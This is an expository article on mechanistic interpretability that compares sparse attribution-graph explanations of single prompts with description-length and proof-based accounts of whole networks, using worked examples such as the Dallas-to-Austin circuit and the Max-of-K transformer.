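# Sparse explanations of single inputs versus explanations of the whole network in mechanistic interpretability

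## What it means to explain a network one input at a time

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network by the steps it computes. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers that no person chose, and researchers look in it for parts they can name and for how those parts affect one another. Many of their methods explain what a network does on one input at a time. For example, researchers may search for the fewest parts that account for what a language model did on a single sentence. They disagree about whether such short explanations describe what the network computes across all its inputs.

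### Weights, activations and layers

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input on the way to its output, so they change with the input. An explanation of one input therefore starts from activations, while a description of the weights applies to all inputs.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the two kinds of component in each layer. Attention moves information between token positions, so that a pronoun's vector can include information from the name it refers to. A multi-layer perceptron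 (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

The classical MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where x is the incoming activation vector, the W's and b's are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice for σ is ReLU, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. Without σ the whole layer would reduce to a single matrix, and one description would serve for every input. With ReLU, some neurons sit at zero on a given input and the rest behave linearly, so on that input the layer again acts like a plain matrix, but on another input it acts like a different one. This is a good part of why explaining a single input is so much easier than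 explaining the layer.

### Features and superposition

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have turned to studying features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and a single number measures how strongly the pattern is present.

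The superposition hypothesis would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to hold more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present makes some absent features appear faintly present too. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to unrelated concepts even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

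### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If few features are present at once, it should be possible to recover them by looking for a way of writing each activation vector as a sum of few directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that does this. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give an approximation ĥ of the original vector. In the standard form, training minimises the loss

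$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

averaged over a large body of text. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the approximation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, and the researcher sets its weight λ. With λ at zero nothing stops the SAE from using thousands of features on every token, and with λ very large it does best to use none and reconstruct nothing.

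Researchers want to minimize L0, the number of nonzero entries in z, usually averaged over inputs. But a slight change to the SAE's weights almost always leaves L0 unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The penalty on size, known as L1, is used instead because it has a slope wherever an entry is nonzero. Some later designs drop L1 and keep only the k largest entries. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites a public SAE for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a dictionary of 25,000 features for activation vectors of 768 numbers and an L0 of 65.

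Neither term of the loss refers to what the network goes on to do with the activations. An SAE rewrites a state of the network, and leaves open how the network got from that state to the next. The transcoder addresses the step itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide, sparse stand-ins for MLP layers, with the loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

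in which TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The penalty is the one from the SAE. The error term is different, because the transcoder receives the input to the MLP and has to predict the MLP's output. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that activity and adds to the output. A transcoder of this kind is "per-layer", since it writes to one layer only; a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that write to later layers as well.

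### Circuits and ablation

Besides identifying features, an explanation needs to state how they work together. A circuit is a subset of the network's computation, made up of nodes, which are components or features, and the connections through which one node influences another. Barez and colleagues distinguish task circuits, which have to account for a set of prompts that exercise one ability, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something, from query circuits, which account for the output on a single prompt. The attribution graph has become a common way to draw a query circuit. It traces how active features influence one another and the output on that prompt.

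Researchers test whether a node belongs in a circuit by ablating it, which means removing or weakening it, and checking whether the output changes. They can remove a node by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything else. Circuits that are small and pass both tests are rare. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in its target behaviour.

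An ablation on one input also leaves much unknown about other inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who patches an early feature for Polish surnames and finds that a later feature depends on it. Even if done well, this experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active on some inputs where the later one is not. The researcher therefore cannot say what the later feature responds to in general.

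### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's. Dunefsky and colleagues measured this by replacing the MLP layer with the transcoder and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if its steps match those the network uses to reach its outputs. Researchers often use "faithfulness" alone for either, which has caused some confusion.

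Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, uses sorting algorithms to explain the difference between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort works from left to right, moving each number into place among those already sorted. The list becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort sorts the two halves separately, which gives 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges them into 1, 2, 3, 4. Each algorithm is a behaviourally faithful account of the other because they return the same answer on every list, but not a mechanistically faithful one, because they reach that answer by different steps.

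Ablation can distinguish two algorithms that normally return the same output. Insertion sort without its last step returns 2, 3, 4, 1, while merge sort without its last step returns 2, 4, 1, 3. Someone who believed that a machine ran insertion sort when it ran merge sort would correctly predict its normal output but not its output after ablation. They would also misjudge how much longer it takes to sort a list ten times as long.

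The worry is milder for SAEs. Olah points out that an SAE models what the activations represent, so if its features are understandable and add up to the activations, they are a valid description of what is there. A transcoder models computation, so it can have understandable features and low error on its training data but compute its outputs differently from the MLP, in which case it may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The difference is limited for a per-layer transcoder, because it has to match the network's true state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that have the same memory contents after every operation are probably the same program. But the transcoder's computation within a layer can still differ from the MLP's.

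### Ten parts or a thousand

A small example shows the trouble with counting active parts. Suppose each input to a network is a combination of ten yes/no properties, and all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations are equally common. The network has ten parts, one for each property, and each part adds its own fixed vector to the output when its property is present. An input has five of the properties on average, so this description of the network, which is the true one, has an L0 (average number of active parts) of 5.

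Now describe the same network by a lookup table with one part per input. The part for the input that has properties 2, 5 and 9 and no others stores the sum of those three vectors as a single vector and is active on that input alone. Exactly one part is active each time, so L0 falls to 1, and the table's output is correct on all 1,024 inputs. In between lie descriptions that merge the properties in small groups and give each combination within a group its own part:

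| Description | Parts in all | Parts active on average |
|---|---|---|
| One part per property | 10 | 5 |
| Five pairs, one part per combination | 15 | 3.75 |
| Two groups of five, one part per combination | 62 | 1.94 |
| One part per input | 1,024 | 1 |

In the two middle rows, a group whose properties are all absent needs no part. Ayonrinde and colleagues work out the general case of the step from the top row to the next. If properties A and B occur with probabilities p(A) and p(B), separate features for them give an L0 of p(A) + p(B). A dictionary with one feature for "A only", one for "B only" and one for "both" reconstructs the activations equally well, with an L0 of p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B), which is lower if A and B ever occur together. They conclude that minimising L0 favours ever larger dictionaries until a single feature is active on each input.

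The lookup table has the best L0 and perfect behavioural faithfulness, but it does not explain how the network works. Ablating the network's part for property 3 changes the output on the 512 inputs that have the property, whereas the table implies that removing a part would affect only one input. A table built from only 1,000 of the inputs would also have no entries for the other 24, while the ten parts would cover those too. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make the same objection using an invented decomposition of a network's weights, in which each training input has its own made-up component that reproduces the right output. They call this "a giant lookup table of the training dataset" and note that they could build it without looking inside the network.

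Researchers don't train dictionaries with one part per input for real language models. They fix the number of features in advance, far below the number of possible texts, so features have to serve many inputs whether or not the loss rewards it. The example shows that a preference for few active parts favors parts specific to single inputs, but experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is in practice. Minimizing the total number of parts instead would not help, because the best description of any network would then be the network itself, as a single part that is always active, which explains nothing. We therefore need a way to weigh the number of parts active on each input against the total number of parts. One candidate is description length, the number of bits it takes to state an explanation.

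Some researchers want a short explanation of each input, which they think a person can read and check, even if the full set of parts is large. Others want a short description of the whole network, built from parts and connections that the network reuses, even if more of them are active at a time. Researchers working on parameter decomposition try to get both by splitting the weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. These groups disagree about whether favoring few active parts misrepresents the mechanism, whether it distorts the parts themselves, and whether explanations of single inputs together explain the network.

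## The case for short explanations of single inputs

One argument for explaining one input at a time is that the explanation can be short enough for a person to read. A large language model may use millions of features over all its inputs but only a few hundred on any one token, so an explanation of a single output can leave out nearly all of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for producing such explanations, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with sparse features, traces how those features led to one output, drops the ones that mattered little, and tests what remains by intervening on the original model.

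### Building a replacement model

The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers all of the model's MLP layers at once. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activities a^ℓ and the predicted MLP outputs ŷ^ℓ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

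JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. The sum runs over all layers up to ℓ because features from each may contribute, and a feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Training minimises the squared error, added up over layers, plus the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

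where λ and c are settings that the researchers choose, and the norm measures the length of all of feature i's decoder vectors together. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at one. Once a feature is clearly active, more activity costs almost nothing, so this penalty comes closer to counting active features than L1 does.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the error was still 21.7 per cent.

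Ameisen and colleagues then replaced the language model's MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions to form the replacement model. Attention works as before. An error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so small errors can compound. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement model that chooses a different token on half the prompts can't fully explain what the original did.

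### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction, and add these differences back as constants, which appear in the final graph as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides its activations by to control their size). The activations and outputs of this local replacement model match the original's exactly on that one prompt.

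The match is no evidence that the explanation is correct, because the added constants guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues liken it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and may drift away from it elsewhere. The benefit of freezing is that the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activity of the source feature, and w is the weight from source to target on this prompt, summed over all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention. A feature's total input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of the values on the arrows into it.

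In a made-up example, a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives an input of 6 from a Texas feature, 3 from a feature for naming capitals and 1 from an error node. These inputs add up to 10, and features with a known meaning account for 9 of that. If the effects interacted nonlinearly, there would be no single correct way to divide the total among the inputs.

The full attribution graph has a node for every active feature at every token position, plus nodes for the prompt tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can't trace the computation back past them.

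### Pruning

Even on a short prompt, such a graph can have millions of arrows. To decide which ones to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale them so that those into each node add up to 1. In the example, the Texas feature then supplies 0.6 of the input to the Austin feature. If the Austin feature in turn supplies half the input to the output node, the path from Texas through Austin has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct arrow of 0.2 from Texas to the output would bring the Texas feature's total influence to 0.5. With all the rescaled arrows in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

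$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default the researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for roughly 98 per cent of what is left. This usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of about 500. It also lowers the graph's completeness by about 20 per cent. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, as opposed to errors and pruned nodes. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a prompt in which the model has to finish the acronym of an invented organisation:

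| Influence kept (roughly) | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A patient reader can follow a graph of 55 nodes. Many pruned graphs are larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers also group similar features by hand into "supernodes". On another acronym prompt, for instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters there, so the researchers treat the three as one. Grouping makes the graph far easier to read, but it depends on the researcher's judgement about what matters on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting tests.

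### Why the features write to many layers

Per-layer transcoders would also yield attribution graphs, but longer ones. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks any information that later layers don't reinforce. To keep a feature available to later layers, a model has to keep amplifying it with neurons in several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. Per-layer transcoders have a copy of the feature at each of those layers, and every copy appears in the graph. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain as one feature that writes to many layers, so the feature appears in the graph only once.

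Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces them all to features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT of 10 million features, compared to 3.7 steps with the same number of per-layer features.

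Shorter chains are also less likely to have a missing link. If a dictionary lacks the feature for one link in a chain of seven, the researcher can't trace the chain any further back. On a prompt from patent documents, researchers could trace a 0.61 share of influence all the way back to the tokens with the CLT, and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The two graphs' completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the CLT's advantage is mostly in tracing whole paths. However, the CLT's layout differs from the model's own, so it may skip steps that the model takes.

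### Why begin with single prompts

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs of features that might be connected. A ten-token prompt with 235 active features per token has only about 2,350 feature nodes and fewer than 3 million possible pairs, and pruning removes most of those. Ameisen and colleagues can also compute weights that apply to every prompt, but some of the largest weights connect features that are never active together.

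Limiting an explanation to a single prompt also makes it testable. If a graph shows Dallas features exciting Texas features, then suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features. Researchers can check this in the original model, without trusting the replacement model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph to find out which. In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" excite a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" features together excite "say Austin" features,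 which promote the output. The graph also has direct arrows from the Dallas features to the answer, so a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before testing them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

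They then tried to replace the intermediate step. They ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find a group of California features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced Sacramento. The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

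Tests of a feature's effects further down the chain, and above all on the model's output, are more informative than tests of its direct effects on other features. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is nearly certain to weaken the features it excites directly, because the test uses the same linear weights as the graph. The interventions are also rather forceful. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so the researchers usually have to push them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. The Sacramento result holds up well against both concerns, because a crude disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right capital by accident.

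Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly in their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In a separate test, they made the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long ones.

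Lindsey and colleagues also value the method because it can find mechanisms that nobody thought to look for. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A researcher who assumed that the model picks its rhymes at the last moment would have had no reason to look at the line break.

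### Small circuits without a dictionary

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes a lot of compute to train and reconstructs the model's activations with some error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University argue that circuits can be small even when they are made of the model's own neurons. Because these neurons are actual parts of the model, there is no reconstruction error to add back.

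They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored every neuron's contribution over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured behavioural faithfulness on 40 new pairs as

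$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is how strongly the model favours the right verb form over the wrong one, C is the model with only the circuit's neurons intact, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all the neurons ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else intact should be 0, since otherwise neurons outside the circuit can do the job too. Averaged over the four patterns, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, a circuit about as small as those made from SAE features.

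Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAEs. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to where researchers took their measurements. An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, but the second weight matrix then mixes the neurons together. Previous work had used the values after this mixing. Using the values before it made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap to SAEs by adopting a better method for scoring contributions. Like circuit tracing, this method treats the nonlinear steps as fixed on a given input.

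This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. But they selected neurons by how active they were, and Arora and colleagues object that a fair test would select them by how much they contribute. Arora and colleagues' own benchmark compared neurons with SAEs, not CLTs, so it is still unclear whether a CLT's features improve on well-chosen neurons.

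They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their tracing returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and steering any other group except the one for "state" also changed the top answer. Changing the activity of one particular neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals.

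Similar steps turned up in a different model with different parts, which makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of CLT training. The agreement circuit also worked for hundreds of sentences, so a small circuit can cover more than a single input, though these sentences all followed four simple patterns. But a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also pruned connections, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

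### Limits that the authors state

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Lindsey and colleagues present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and don't claim that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

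Frozen attention causes many of the failures. A graph can trace the information that attention moves from one token to another, but it can't show why the model moved it. For example, Haiku correctly answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes this answer mainly to a feature that is active on the correct option, and leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and work on this gap has continued since. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the public graphs, announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026.

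Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. A CLT is likely to predict worst on unusual prompts like this, and many of them are among the prompts a safety researcher would most want to understand.

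By default, a graph of active features also omits inactive ones, including those the model has suppressed. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about a partly familiar name, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and another about an invented Michael Batkin, but this method works only if the researcher already suspects what is missing.

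It is also hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, as each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts. Larger CLTs reconstructed the model better, but their features were more specific, which made this problem worse. Two graphs may therefore have no features in common even if the model did the same thing on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues write that circuit research would ideally produce interpretable units and connections that are "globally valid", and that their own graphs are valid only locally.

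## The case for a short description of the whole network

An attribution graph with 55 nodes is short partly because it leaves out the dictionary that its features come from. A ten-word label for each of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT would come to 300 million words. Someone reading one graph can ignore nearly all of these labels, but will need new ones as they read more graphs. Researchers who want a short description of the whole network therefore count everything an explanation uses across all inputs toward its length, including parts that are inactive on most of them.

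### Total description length

Description length measures this charge in bits. Suppose a sender wants a colleague to be able to reconstruct what a network did on a large set of inputs. The sender transmits the dictionary of parts once. For each input x, the sender then lists the active parts and adds a correction for whatever those parts fail to reproduce. The total is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_x L(\text{active parts on } x) + \sum_x L(\text{unexplained on } x)$$

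Under the minimum description length principle, from statistics, the best description is the one with the lowest total length. L0 measures only the middle term, and does so imperfectly, since picking one part from a million takes about 20 bits and picking one from ten takes fewer than 4. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the same principle as their reason for splitting a network's weights into parts, though they minimise description length per data point.

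Take the network with ten yes/no properties again, and suppose that it takes 100 bits to store a part. With each of the 1,024 inputs counted once, the four descriptions have these lengths:

| Description | Parts in all | Bits for the dictionary | Bits to name active parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part per property | 10 | 1,000 | 10,240 | 11,240 |
| Five pairs, one part per combination | 15 | 1,500 | 10,240 | 11,740 |
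| Two groups of five, one part per combination | 62 | 6,200 | 10,240 | 16,440 |
| One part per input | 1,024 | 102,400 | 10,240 | 112,640 |

All four descriptions reproduce the outputs exactly, so there are no errors to correct. All four also need 10 bits per input to name the active parts. For the reusable parts, the 10 bits are ten yes/no answers, and for the lookup table, they select one of 1,024 = 2¹⁰ entries. Only the dictionaries differ in length, and ranking the four descriptions by dictionary length reverses their ranking by L0.

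The gap depends on how much data the sender has to transmit. If each combination came up 1,000 times, naming the active parts would take 10.24 million bits under every description, so the total message would be only about 1 per cent longer with the lookup table than with the reusable parts. But a language model rarely receives the same long text twice, so a lookup table would have to keep growing, whereas a dictionary of reusable parts could stay the same size.

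### Choosing SAEs by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing SAEs by description length in place of L0. In their version, the sender transmits a layer's activations by sending the SAE's decoder once and the nonzero features for every token. With enough tokens the decoder's share becomes negligible, so their comparisons count only the bits per token. An upper estimate is

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

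where D is the number of features in the dictionary, log₂ D is the number of bits it takes to say which feature is active, and B is the number of bits it takes to say how active it is. A wider dictionary usually has a lower L0 at the same reconstruction error, but each active feature then takes more bits to name. The shortest description can therefore have a dictionary of middling width.

For the public GPT-2 SAE, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits for each strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme would have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket, and adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is still the shortest, but by a smaller margin. The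 comparison also favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations while the alternatives lose nothing. However, the extreme dictionary would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, so a count that included the dictionary itself would rule it out.

To find which dictionary size gives the shortest description, they trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They compared only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, so that the correction term could not affect the ranking. The narrowest SAEs used many features per image, which looked like dots or small fragments, while the widest used few, which looked like whole digits from the dataset. Description length was lowest at intermediate widths, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but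 digits are much simpler than text, and the judgement that strokes are the right parts came from looking at pictures of the features.

Minimising description length and minimising L0 also give different results when features form a hierarchy. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. An SAE could have one feature for birds and another for all other animals, which gives an L0 of 0.5. It could instead have an "animal" feature and a "bird" feature that the sender describes only if "animal" is active. L0 then rises to 0.75, but the average description length falls from 1.62 bits to 1.5. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchy always takes fewer bits, although it never has a lower L0. Similarly, merging two properties into combined features shortens the description only if the properties occur together often enough.

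A short code can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, far too many to check for interactions. Much of the case for SAEs depends on this requirement, because minimising the number of bits does not by itself favour parts that people can understand.

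### Parts, wiring and interpretation

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) extend description length to the whole computation. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box stands for a function, such as multiplication by a particular matrix. An interpretation explains every box, and each explanation must agree with what the box computes.

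They split the cost of describing the network into two terms:

$$L(\text{network}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term on the right side is the complexity of the explanation. The second is the information needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network, which corresponds to the unexplained bits in the total above. Researchers have the network's exact weights, so Gauderis and colleagues don't need to trade one term against the other. They set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it. The limit applies to each component separately, so an explanation that reaches the right outputs by the wrong steps would fail.

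The complexity of an explanation depends on who is reading it, and no one has a direct way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore use an upper bound, the compositional description length:

$$L = L(D) + \sum_{f} L([\![f]\!]) + L^{\text{int}}$$

L(D) is the number of bits for the wiring diagram, and the sum is the number of bits for the functions in the boxes. Together they make up the representation complexity. The interpretation complexity, Lⁱⁿᵗ, is the number of bits needed to relate those functions to concepts a person has. Splitting a box into simpler ones usually saves bits on the functions but adds wiring. Under the parsimony criterion, a split that shortens the representation improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

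This formula has no term for individual inputs, because it describes the function a network computes, however many inputs pass through it. A decomposition therefore has to give a shorter description than treating the network as one undivided box. In the worked example, a linear classifier takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts for 8 bits, and each box or wire for 16. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an early stage that feeds an animal head and a colour head reduces this to 1,824 bits, because there are fewer weights. Removing the connection from the early stage to the colour head, which doesn't need it, reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

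The direction of these inequalities depends on the constants, although Gauderis and colleagues write that the direction matters more. If a box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the undivided matrix would be the shortest description. Gauderis and colleagues also assign no number to the interpretation complexity, but suggest choosing a code that gives short lengths to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. A shorter description is then easier to understand to the extent that this expectation is correct.

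### Proofs that cover every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation of a whole network by measuring how much it shortens a proof about the network, so they don't need to measure the length of the explanation itself. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs is to run it on every one. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a great deal of computation and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to deal with many inputs at once, and so prove nearly as high an accuracy with much less computation.

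Each of their proofs guarantees a lower bound b on the network's average accuracy s̄. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute b, and its tightness by the ratio b/s̄. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the values that would lower accuracy the most, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never to a false one. Ordinary ablation is less strict because it doesn't test the worst case.

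They tested the idea on Max-of-K, the task of finding the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which allows about 16.8 million sequences. They trained a small transformer with one attention head and no MLP from 151 random seeds, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average. The networks use a simple method in which the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

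Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Four of them show the range:

| Proof strategy | Operations (nearest power of 2) | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate how attention is computed | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

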